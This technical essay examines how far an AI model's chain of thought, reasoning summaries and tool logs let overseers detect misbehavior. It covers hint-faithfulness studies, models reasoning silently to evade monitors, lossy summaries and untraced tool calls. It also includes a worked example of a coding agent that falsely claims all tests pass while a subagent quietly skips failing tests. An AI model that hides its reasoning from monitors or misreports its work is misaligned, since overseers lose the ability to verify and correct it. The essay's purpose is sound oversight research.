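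The same model can also disclose one influence and omit another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

Researchers have also tested faithfulness without hints. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If damaging the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that text. The results varied considerably by task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues measured the numerical activity inside models and found that they often reached an answer early but kept generating text that read as if the answer were still undecided.

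Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied that such results make reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it need not mention the professor. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), they studied hints too complex for the model to use without writing out steps. A detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used the hint, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases in which it had not.

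This reply is persuasive for misbehavior that takes planning, and it helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Baker and colleagues caught o3-mini cheating by reading its reasoning. Yet when Chen and colleagues used training that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Getting around a set of software tests usually takes several steps, whereas a model can copy a hinted letter without any intermediate steps. By the same logic, an overseer should not expect to find simple influences, such as the angry tone of the kettle complaint, mentioned in the reasoning.

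Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if misbehavior were rare. Suppose a model used a forbidden shortcut in 100 out of 10,000 tasks. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so nearly four out of five flags would be wrong. Someone would have to review the flagged cases, which would also require the raw reasoning.

### Newer models may reveal less

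The METR argument applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of those than there were in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests what models can do without written working by giving them mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. A newer model's reasoning may therefore contain no trace of a hint that would have forced an older model to show its work.

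In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute concluded that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what affects how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. They found that models perform better without written reasoning as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model has completed only its initial training on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts the next token. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped it reason without writing.

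Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text generated by other models could also increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The researchers also call the abilities to solve problems silently and to control written reasoning imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can leave a topic out of its reasoning when told to may never do so unprompted.

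The link with perplexity is the more troubling of these findings because a model's initial training aims mainly to improve its text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that each improvement in perplexity reliably increases what models can do without written reasoning. If that is right, written reasoning will become less informative through ordinary progress, even at a company that never trains its models to hide anything. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

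The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply but continued to fail. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time.

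That reassurance applies to the models of early 2026. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted at length in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports substantially greater control than in OpenAI's earlier models. It also reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The effect of reinforcement learning on control is also unsettled. It reduced one small model's control more than tenfold in the March tests, but the November study found that it can increase control. The effect may depend on the model or on what the training rewards.

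A monitor that reads only answers still misses whatever a model does write in its reasoning, and OpenAI continues to give its monitor for Astra both the reasoning and the actions. But the uplift from reading the reasoning, as measured on o3-mini or GPT-5 Thinking, may overstate the uplift for a current model, so an overseer who relies on reasoning needs a new measurement for each release.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to write whatever satisfies one. It was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one after compression, one after training against a monitor and one after training on synthetic documents, and all three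 became easier to monitor. Training can therefore restore lost information, but these were test models with known defects, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a model like Astra, which can solve many problems without writing out the steps.

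## How well reasoning summaries match the reasoning they replace

The monitors in these experiments caught more misbehavior when they could read the model's own reasoning. Developers who use a closed model usually get a summary instead, so they benefit only if the summary keeps the passages that reveal misbehavior. An overseer can't tell whether it does from the summary alone.

The summarizer, usually a separate model whose output the reasoning model never sees, selects what to keep. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. In the kettle case, the customer mostly needs to know about the 30-day window, while an auditor needs to know about the exception the model found and withheld. A summarizer that hasn't been told what the auditor is looking for could reasonably drop the exception.

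### How a summary can mislead

The kettle summary misled by omission, although everything in it was true. A summary can also mislead by changing the order of events. If the model had written "Decline" first and listed its reasons afterwards, a summary reading "I checked the delivery date, found it outside the window and declined" would contain only correct facts but present a justification as the cause of the decision.

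Other changes affect how the reader judges the quality of the thinking. A summarizer can state a guess as fact or turn garbled text into clean prose. It can also cover only the last part of a long passage, so a model that spent thousands of tokens on a problem appears to have thought only about formatting its answer. The omission is easier to detect when the summary is empty, because a reader who checks the token count can see that reasoning is missing.

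Omissions and distortions need separate measures. The measure for omissions is the *keep rate*, the share of important passages that the summary keeps, where a passage is important if it would change an overseer's verdict. The measure for distortions is the share of the summary's statements that the reasoning supports with the same degree of confidence. Both are needed because an empty summary makes no unsupported statements but has a keep rate of zero.

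### Summaries compared with the hidden reasoning

Outsiders normally can't compare a closed model's reasoning with its summary. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning through a flaw that the providers have since fixed (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). On competitive programming problems from Codeforces, the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary.

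The researchers then examined what the summaries had changed, using problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They kept only the recovered texts whose length was within 5% of the provider's reported reasoning token count. This left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, each for a different problem. They used language models to help find suspicious cases and also inspected every pair of texts by hand.

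In nine of the 18 Opus texts, the model stated the answer before deriving it. This matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to judge mathematical ability, because a model that remembers an answer can write out a derivation it did not need. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the summaries of eight of these nine texts also gave the answer first.

The ninth summary also kept more than that count implies. The problem asks for the area of a rectangle inside a circle, and both the hidden reasoning and the summary begin by giving the answer as 293. The hidden reasoning then says "Let me verify by computing", where the summary has "Let me set up coordinates". The calculations that follow are the same. A reader of the summary can still see that the answer came first, but the phrase that identified the calculation as a check is missing.

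These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that its researchers found a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries. Its main example is a problem about the distances from a point to the corners of a pentagon. In the hidden reasoning, the model begins by calling this a known AIME problem and giving the answer, 60. It then alternates between calculating and trying to recall the solution, and at one point attributes the problem to the 2019 competition. The summary opens with the law of cosines and proceeds like an ordinary derivation. This is a serious distortion, but the example is probably not one of the nine counted cases, since the only summary singled out among those is the one about the rectangle.

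Two more of the 33 pairs show different faults. In one, on a problem about the area of a triangular region, Opus recalled a possible area involving the number 225, put a question mark after it and abandoned it. The summary reported the 225 as a fact, then gave the correct area, 507√3, a few sentences later. An attentive reader might have noticed a problem, because the question asks for the sum of the two numbers in the area, and the summary's answer, 510, fits 507 and 3 but not 225 and 3.

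This mistake may come from summarizing the reasoning before it is finished. Anthropic can stream a summary while Claude is still thinking, so the summarizer may have written about the 225 before Claude had done the correct calculation. Panfilov and colleagues instead suggest that it happened because a less capable model was summarizing the work of a more capable one. Both explanations are plausible, and the examples don't show which is correct.

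The other fault, leaving out the reasoning that produced the answer, is the most damaging for an overseer. GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the probability that a certain letter appears in the last of six alphabetized pairs. In its hidden reasoning, the model counted 1,920 favorable arrangements out of 10,395, reduced the fraction to 128/693 and ended with a short passage about presenting the answer. The summary, headed "Formulating steps", covered only that last passage and contained no mathematics. A reader could not have checked the method from it and might have concluded that the model hadn't used one.

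The comparison shows that serious distortions happen, but it can't establish how often. If summaries dropped an answer-first statement 40% of the time, a sample of nine would have at most one loss about 7% of the time. The statement also comes at the beginning of the reasoning, where a summarizer is unlikely to miss it. A single suspicious sentence in the middle of 20,000 tokens would be a harder test. All 33 texts concern competition problems, some of which the model seems to have remembered, so the results may not apply to an agent that edits files or handles refunds.

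The researchers also had no original text to check the recovered text against. Matching token counts make it unlikely that a large part is missing, but can't confirm individual words. The finding about the rectangle depends on a single phrase, which is much shorter than the 5% margin. The formatting-only summary is stronger evidence, because small errors in the recovered text could not explain why the summary omits a whole calculation.

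### When the reasoning is hard to read

Summaries can also hide that the reasoning was barely readable. Panfilov and colleagues found compressed, repetitive language in many GPT reasoning texts. In one, where a user had asked GPT-5 to repair a broken operating system, fragments include "Time soared" and "Focus on marinade". The model works out that a memory-clearing step did not cause the fault, but later considers telling the user that it did.

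An overseer would want to know about both the confusion and the contradiction, but a summary in ordinary English could report the proposed cause and mention neither. The reader would then have no reason to doubt the diagnosis or suspect that a monitor might struggle with the original text.

Plain-language versions of reasoning are still useful if the original remains available. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning. Readers of that report can check a doubtful phrase against the original, which they can't do when a summary replaces it.

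Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a readability score for their models' reasoning, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy to follow. A language model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores. It must read the raw reasoning, because a score based on summaries would measure how well the summarizer writes. Readability is one of five indicators they propose, none of which measures how accurately summaries reflect the reasoning. However, another of the five is access to unsummarized reasoning for qualified outsiders, who could then measure that accuracy themselves.

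### Short summaries and empty ones

The token check for hidden reasoning also gives the ratio of the length of the billed reasoning to the length of its summary, which helps spot unusual cases. If most summaries of a model's work are about a fifth as long as the reasoning and one is a fiftieth as long, that one is worth examining.

A low ratio, however, doesn't mean that a summary is faithful, because the ratio measures only how much text was removed. The summary of the rectangle problem was nearly as long as the reasoning but still lost the phrase about verification. A high ratio can be harmless if the model repeated the same calculation ten times. The keep rate measures whether any of the removed text mattered.

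An empty summary leaves nothing to assess. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court would find a violation. The first of their three prompts gave only basic instructions, the second included an expert's step-by-step method, and the third had the model work out a method from the court's official guide.

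| Prompt | Average billed reasoning tokens | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 50% |
| Expert's method | 2,016 | 20% |
| Method from the official guide | 3,550 | 7% |

Empty summaries became rarer as the reasoning grew longer. This fits what a developer in OpenAI's forum suspected, that short reasoning gets no summary. But length may not be the cause, because the prompts also differed in content and the third used a higher reasoning setting. The reasoning also wasn't very short under the basic prompt, where 1,709 tokens would fill two or three printed pages. The model was assessing facts supplied in the prompt, which suggests that empty summaries are not limited to the tool-using requests OpenAI had mentioned.

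Raina and colleagues graded the model's written legal assessment rather than the summaries they received, because they regarded a summary as at best a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest. Their study therefore measures how often summaries were missing, not how accurate they were.

Both problems reduce what an overseer can find. If half of the summaries are empty and the other half keep 60% of the revealing passages, the summaries keep only 30% of them overall. This assumes that revealing passages are equally common in the reasoning behind both groups, which is doubtful given the gaps around tool calls.

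### What readers do with different formats

A summary may help or hinder its reader even if it keeps every important fact. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how the layout of reasoning affects people's ability to find mistakes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering problems in six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors and rated how much they would rely on error-free solutions to another problem.

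| Format | Chosen as favorite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located | Reliance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority choice among several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
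| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The plan-first format was the most popular and received the second-highest reliance rating, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain steps. A neat structure can evidently make reasoning more appealing without making it easier to check. Participants' preferences were not entirely misleading, since they voted ordered subproblems the best format for locating errors. They found 90.5% of the errors in that format, although they also raised the most false alarms.

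The exact differences are uncertain because each participant judged each format only once in the error task, so every false-alarm rate is based on fewer than 50 judgments. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats.

Lim and colleagues varied how the model wrote its solution, but did not compare raw reasoning with a provider's summary. Their solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the plain version is more like a clear worked answer than thousands of tokens of scratch work. A good summary might be easier to check than the original. But an overseer choosing between summary styles should measure how many errors people find with each, instead of asking which they prefer.

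Automated monitors may benefit from shorter text too. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. A monitor that read only the model's written thoughts caught 20.0% of subtle hidden tasks with the mode on and 61.7% with it off, even though the records were about ten times shorter with it off. One reason was that signs of suspicious behavior were easier to find in shorter text. The other was that the monitor gave unusually low suspicion scores to benign records from the mode-off model, which made the suspicious ones easier to distinguish.

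*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found, by contrast, that longer explanations from a model made the monitor less likely to miss misbehavior. The two findings are compatible if extra text helps when it adds evidence and hurts when it makes evidence harder to find. Neither experiment isolates the effect of summarizing, because the model wrote different text in each condition. Isolating it would require a monitor to judge the same reasoning in its original and summarized forms.

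METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures the share of runs in which an agent completes a forbidden side task and the monitor fails to flag it. This metric would suit a comparison of summaries with raw reasoning. METR compares monitors with and without access to reasoning, but its label for visible reasoning covers both raw and summarized text. Its results therefore show how much access to reasoning helps a monitor, but can't by themselves show how much of that benefit is lost when a summary replaces the raw text.

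### A test with an open-weight model

Anyone who can run an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can make the comparison, using records from a planted-hint experiment. They could collect 100 replies in which a hint changed the answer and 100 in which the model was given a hint but kept its original answer. The second group matters because a vague summary, such as "I considered the professor's view", could make it look as if the hint changed the answer when it didn't.

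A second model then summarizes each piece of reasoning to about a fifth of its length. Its instructions should not mention hints, or it will preserve the sentences the test is meant to check. A person marks the telling passages in the raw text before reading the summaries, so that the summaries don't influence the choice.

The same monitor judges each reply three times in separate sessions, once with the raw reasoning, once with the summary and once with the answer alone. Its instructions and flagging threshold must stay the same. It should see the original question without the hint, or it could flag the reply by comparing the hint with the answer. Having the monitor judge the raw version a second time shows how often its verdict changes by chance.

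Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misbehavior when it can read the passage that reveals it, and summaries keep that passage 60% of the time. If nothing else reveals the misbehavior, a monitor that reads only summaries catches 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of cases. Improving the monitor can raise this to at most 60%, because the summaries omit the passage in the other 40% of cases.

Usually the answer gives some clue as well. If *k* is the keep rate, *d* the detection rate with the passage present and *b* the detection rate without it, then detection from summaries is *kd* + (1 − *k*)*b*. With *b* at 20%, the result is 57% plus 8%, or 65%. The full results might look like this:

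| Monitor reads | Caught, out of 100 guilty | Flagged, out of 100 innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning and answer | 95 | 12 |
| Summary and answer | 65 | 5 |
| Answer only | 20 | 3 |

Raw reasoning adds 75 catches to the 20 from answers alone, and summaries add 45. The summaries therefore keep 60% of the benefit, which equals the keep rate in this simple model. If the share in a real test is lower than the keep rate, the summaries may be keeping the telling passages but wording them too weakly for the monitor to notice. A higher share would suggest that condensing the text made the remaining evidence easier to find.

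The comparison has to include how many bad replies the monitor catches, not only how many of its flags are false alarms. With summaries, 65 of the monitor's 70 flags are correct (93%), compared with 95 of 107 (89%) with raw reasoning. A safety team that reviewed only the flagged replies would conclude that summaries worked better, even though with summaries the monitor missed 30 more replies it should have flagged.

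The tester should then read the cases that the monitor caught from the raw text but missed from the summary. If the summary left out the passage that revealed the problem, the summarizer caused the miss; otherwise the monitor did. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* includes an example of a monitor error, which a different summarizer would not fix. A model openly wrote that it had used a misleading clue, and the monitor judged this reasonable.

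With 100 guilty replies, a detection rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so detecting small differences between summarizers would require more replies. The result applies only to the summarizer and instructions that the tester chose. OpenAI and Anthropic may use better summarizers or instructions, or ones that remove material for reasons unrelated to length. Testing several summarizers, including one that receives the reasoning in pieces, would show how much the result depends on the summarizer.

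An outsider can test a closed model by planting hints and counting how often the summaries mention them, but the count combines the faithfulness of the reasoning with the fidelity of the summaries. Suppose the summaries mention the hint in 40 of the 100 answers it influenced. The reasoning may have mentioned it in only those 40, or it may have mentioned it in 90 and the summarizer dropped 50 of the mentions. The first case would point to a problem with the model and the second to a problem with the summarizer, and only someone with the raw text can tell which it is.

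## Tracing tool calls that the interface leaves out

A tool call usually leaves a trace outside the model's own text. It opens a file, queries a database or fetches a web page, and the systems involved often keep their own logs. Someone who sees little of a model's activity in the interface can therefore still find out a good deal about what it did. Hidden reasoning leaves no such trace, so an overseer has nothing to check a summary of it against. A user's picture of a model's tool use can be wrong for five reasons, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

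| What happened | What the user may see | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers ran a call during hidden reasoning | Only the answer | API response; logs of the system the call reached |
| The application collapsed the call | "Read 3 files" | API response or stored transcript |
| Software added text to the model's input | Nothing | The complete input sent to the model |
| Another agent did the work | A status line or short report | That agent's own transcript |
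| The model described a call it never made | A claim in the answer | Every record, none of which has a matching call |

### Calls run on the provider's servers

In the kettle case, the shop's own program looked up the order, so the shop could see the request. But when the provider runs a search tool, the request and result may never leave the provider's computers. For example, if a host runs gpt-oss's built-in browser and Python tools but returns only the answer, it leaves out the tool calls along with the reasoning, because the model normally writes both to the analysis channel.

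Anthropic's API response labels tool calls that run on Anthropic's servers "server_tool_use" and calls that the developer's program has to run "tool_use". A log viewer that looks only for "tool_use" will miss any server-run calls.

The developer's network log doesn't record a tool call when the provider's computers make the request, but the owner of the website or database that received the request can still check for it. An auditor could put a page at a new, unguessable address on a server they control, ask the model to summarize it, and look for the visit in the server's log. A confident summary with no visit in the log would be strong evidence that the model invented the summary.

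### The dispute over file names in Claude Code

In early 2026, Claude Code began showing a count, such as "Read 4 files", instead of the names of the files it read. Users objected, and bcherny, who signs as Boris from the Claude Code team, defended the change in a Hacker News thread. The first version of the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, but the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its full output would flood a terminal. The team had used the condensed view internally for over a month, and bcherny said most users preferred it.

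The objectors wanted the file names mostly so they could interrupt the agent. One wrote that seeing the wrong file early let them stop the agent and add context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another worked on a large codebase where files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of the business, and needed only the first few seconds of file names to know that the agent was in the right place. Several asked what anyone could do with a bare count, and bcherny replied that it gives some understanding of the model's activity, which did not really answer the question.

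The team restored the file names in "verbose mode" and moved the more detailed output to a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O. This caused more confusion because users assumed that verbose mode still printed everything, and bcherny conceded that the team probably should have renamed the mode. One user found that Ctrl+O expanded only the last four messages and that showing the rest took a second shortcut.

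bcherny also suggested that future versions may hide more "as intelligence and trust increase". That is reasonable for a user who mainly wants finished work. It is a poor rule for an overseer, whose job is to find out whether the trust is deserved.

*Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for a third-party patch, explains that Claude Code displayed file names while a call was running and discarded them when the row collapsed. An auditor can still recover the names from the session files on the user's disk. fooxytv's *verbose* offers a viewer that turns these files into a timeline of prompts, tool calls and results, and Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* describes another tool for this purpose. But a transcript only helps afterwards, so it can't replace a live display for someone who wants to stop a mistake.

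Other programming tools differ in how much tool detail they show. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares Claude Code's condensed default with that of Qwen Code, which shows detailed tool output unless the user turns it off. A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* that the filename appeared during "Reading" and then vanished, leaving only "Read". Cursor's staff suspected that an add-on making many tool calls was the cause, so the omission may have been a fault rather than a design choice. Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code has since gained a Focus view, which puts all of a turn's tool activity behind one expandable row.

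Hidden text matters most when a person has to approve an action. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code's list of recently blocked calls so that users can no longer approve a call they cannot read in full, including one that doesn't fit on the terminal screen.

### Progress updates

Before a tool call, seven recent Claude models can write a *progress update*, a short note on what the model just found and what it will do next. In Anthropic's example, the model writes that a program never renews an expired login token and says it will edit the file auth.py.

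The display setting determines whether anyone sees the note, which arrives as an empty block by default. Sonnet 5.5 also has a mode that turns off thinking before an answer and returns the notes as readable text.

The text is a summary, normally a sentence or two, although the developer pays for the full note. When the developer sends the block back with the next request, the model gets the full note again. The model and the person watching it can therefore work from different versions of the same message.

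Progress updates are convenient for users but give overseers a weak record of tool calls. The model writes at most one per tool call and can skip any of them. Anthropic warns that the models write fewer at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, where an overseer would most want them. Each note comes before its call, so it doesn't show whether the action succeeded. If the edit to auth.py fails, the note about it remains on the screen. If the response hits a length limit soon after a tool call, the last note may read only "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

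### Text the model read and the user did not

A complete list of tool calls can still leave out what influenced the answer, because software also adds text to the model's input from tool results, stored memories, retrieved documents and plugins. If a shop's order database returned a staff note reading "third complaint this year" along with the price of a kettle, the list of calls would not show the customer that the model had read the note.

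Claude Code's plugins, called mods, can attach text when the user submits a prompt. According to the changelog, Anthropic has kept this text in the user's turn since November 2026 instead of sending it as a system message. An auditor reading the model's input could therefore mistake a plugin's words for the user's. Until the same month, a hook (a program set to run at a certain point in a session) could also replace a user's answer to a question from Claude in Anthropic's Cowork cloud sessions. Claude now receives the original answer.

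Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, found that models' reasoning reveals such influences less often when the text comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue to the user's views. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer that preference. The dataset has 5,000 prompts with a clue and 100 without.

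Among the answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers then measured how many had reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. This test is stricter than the keyword search in Young's hint experiments because reasoning that only mentions the clue does not count. The share was higher for clues in the user's message on all 15 models, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Plain summaries also led to more of these statements than raw material did on every model.

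The 77-point gap is less alarming than it looks because the OLMo models seldom followed clues from tools. A better measure of what an overseer would miss is the share of all prompts with a clue where the answer followed the clue but the reasoning did not state the decision to do so. If *f* is the share of answers that follow the clue and *v* is the share of those where the reasoning states the decision, the measure is *f*(1 − *v*). Suppose a model follows 55% of the clues in user messages and states the decision in 80% of those cases, but follows 45% of the clues in tool results and states the decision in half of those cases. The measure is then 11% for user messages and 22.5% for tool results, even though the model followed clues from tools less often. In the experiment, the measure was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results on every model.

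Seeing the reasoning helped a monitor little when the clue came from a tool. Gema and colleagues scored monitors by how often they ranked a tailored record above an untailored one, where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the monitor, scores were between 0.71 and 0.73 in all conditions. Adding the reasoning raised the score by 0.010 to 0.019 for clues in the user's message, and by amounts indistinguishable from zero for clues in tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, adding the reasoning raised the score by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition, so the result depends partly on the monitor.

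Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. The gap narrowed on the three Qwen models mostly because they more often tailored their responses to clues in the user's message without saying so, which is not an improvement.

The experiment can show only so much about agents at work, because the researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves. No model chose to look up the user's preferences, and a model might say more about information it had sought out. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. A second judge model found more open statements from every model, but the main findings held. It is still fairly clear that an overseer who wants to know what influenced an answer needs to see the tool results, and shouldn't rely on them appearing in the reasoning.

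### Work by other agents and plugins

An agent can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a second run of a model with its own instructions and tool calls. The user's main screen then shows the handover and perhaps a short report. When Claude Code's automatic safety check failed to return an answer about a subagent's tool call, this "used to leave nothing in the main view", according to Anthropic. The company added a notice in November 2026 and, three days later, a list of finished subagents so that users can reopen one after it has disappeared from the screen.

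Stored records can also be split across sessions. On servers that an organization runs itself, a Claude Code session started inside another session now gets its own ID and transcript by default, though a setting makes the two share them as before. An auditor who collects only the parent session's transcript will miss what the inner session did. Sessions in the desktop application can also message each other, and Anthropic has raised the limit from 10 to 20 messages before a session must wait for the user to type.

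Mods make tracing harder because they can make their own tool calls. Claude can write mods, and in two of Claude Code's permission modes they now turn on without asking the user. Their tool calls no longer raise a permission prompt either, although an organization's policies and any rules that forbid an action still apply. If a mod changes a file, the file system's log will show a change that the model never requested through a tool call. The model may still be responsible for that change if it wrote the mod.

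### Calls the model never made

A model can also describe a search or a test run that never happened. This can begin when the model writes a tool call into its answer as plain text, a fault that Anthropic has documented in Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled. Because the call lacks the usual markers, the parser treats it as part of the answer and no program runs it.

In the kettle case, the customer would see something like {"order_id": "5512"} in the chat. Without the markers, nothing stops generation at the end of the call, so the model can go on writing without the result it needs. Any delivery date it then gives would be a guess. Text that resembles a tool call isn't always a leak, since a model explaining how to use an API may print one as an example. The API's list of calls shows which of the two it is.

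Other cases leave no odd text behind. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking off, can skip a tool call it needs when the developer also asks for the answer in JSON, a structured format with named fields. If one field is "delivery_date", the model may well fill it in without making the call, and the reply will look complete. In a milder case from the Claude Code thread, a user reported that the model often wrote in its thinking that it needed to look for several things but then did not. That user had relied on the visible thinking to catch this.

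### Reconciling the records

Overseers can check for all of these cases by comparing the model's account of its work, the API's list of calls, and a record that neither the model nor the application wrote.

The auditor first lists every action claimed in the final answer and the progress updates, along with its target, such as a file or a web address. The auditor then lists the tool calls, including server-run calls and those in the transcripts of any subagents. Each call should have a matching result, because a request alone doesn't show that anything ran. The third record might be a file system log, a database's query log, a network log or a test server's report. The agent must not be able to edit it, or it would be no more independent than the agent's answer. The auditor then matches entries across the three records by time and target.

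| Model's account | API's list | Independent record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The action took place; the result still needs checking |
| yes | yes | no | The call failed, or something blocked or stopped it |
| yes | no | yes | A subagent or the provider's servers did the work |
| yes | no | no | The model invented the action, or the call leaked as text |
| no | yes | yes | The model left the action out of its report |
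| no | no | yes | A plugin, another session or a person did it |

These are starting points, and harmless differences are common. A log can be incomplete, or two clocks can be out of sync. The counts in official telemetry can also change between versions. In November, for example, Anthropic stopped including two of Claude Code's built-in hooks in some of its totals. Collecting records promptly also helps, because Claude Code no longer uploads a debug log when a session ends on an organization's own servers. A failed session's log may exist only on the machine that ran it.

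A second model can help with the comparison but can't replace the independent record. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes an optional feature in which a side agent rereads the conversation and points out things the user may have missed, such as a result that may be wrong. The side agent has no tools and can't read files, so it could notice that an answer contradicts the transcript but couldn't check the transcript against the files on disk.

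### An agent reports that all tests pass

Suppose the kettle shop asks a programming agent to extend its refund window from 30 to 45 days. The shop's 240 automated tests run on a separate server, and the agent cannot edit that server's reports. The agent finishes at 14:08.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent's answer | "I extended the refund window and ran the full suite. All 240 tests pass." |
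| Calls in the main session | 14:00 read refunds.py<br>14:01 edit refunds.py<br>14:02 ask a subagent to update the tests<br>14:05 run all tests; the result is a background task ID<br>14:07 read the output file: 180 passed, 0 failed |
| File log | 14:01 refunds.py changed<br>14:03 test_refunds.py changed |
| Test server's report | Finished at 14:10: 231 passed, 3 failed, 6 skipped |

The answer already conflicts with the list of calls, because at 14:07 the agent had seen 180 passes and had no basis for the other 60. The result of the 14:05 call shows why. Anthropic explains that when a command exceeds its time limit, Claude Code normally moves it to the background instead of stopping it, and that a background command immediately returns a task ID while its output goes to a file. The agent in this example read that file before the tests had finished. A condensed view would have shown this step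 as "Read 1 file".

The test server's report shows that the claim was false as well as premature. Of the last 60 tests, 51 passed, three failed and six did not run. The file log shows an edit to test_refunds.py at 14:03 that does not appear in the main session. The time matches the subagent's work, and the subagent's transcript shows that it marked the six tests to be skipped because they still expected a 30-day window. It reported only "Tests updated." to the main agent.

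So the main agent overstated what it had seen, but it probably didn't know about the skipped tests. It is harder to establish whether it overstated the result knowingly. Its reasoning at 14:07 might contain "180 so far, the rest should be fine", or it might show that the agent mistook a partial result for a final one. We can't tell which from the three records, and might not be able to from a summary of that reasoning either.

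The shop should correct the six skipped tests to expect 45 days and run the suite again. Each skipped test could pass or fail, so the true number of failures could be anywhere from three to nine.

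## Text lost to stop sequences, length limits and turn changes

The kettle shop's programming agent misreported its tests because it mistook a partial output for a complete one. People can make the same mistake with a model's replies, because the text on the screen can look the same whether the model finished, a developer's setting stopped it or it reached a length limit. The API normally records the reason, but the application may not pass it on.

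### How a reply ends

After each token, the server checks whether to stop. It stops if the model has produced its end token, which marks the reply as complete, or if the text now ends with a *stop sequence*, a string the developer chose in advance. It also stops if the output reaches the request's token limit, or if the input and output together fill the *context window*, the most text the model can handle at once.

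The table gives the values from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. OpenAI has two APIs, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses.

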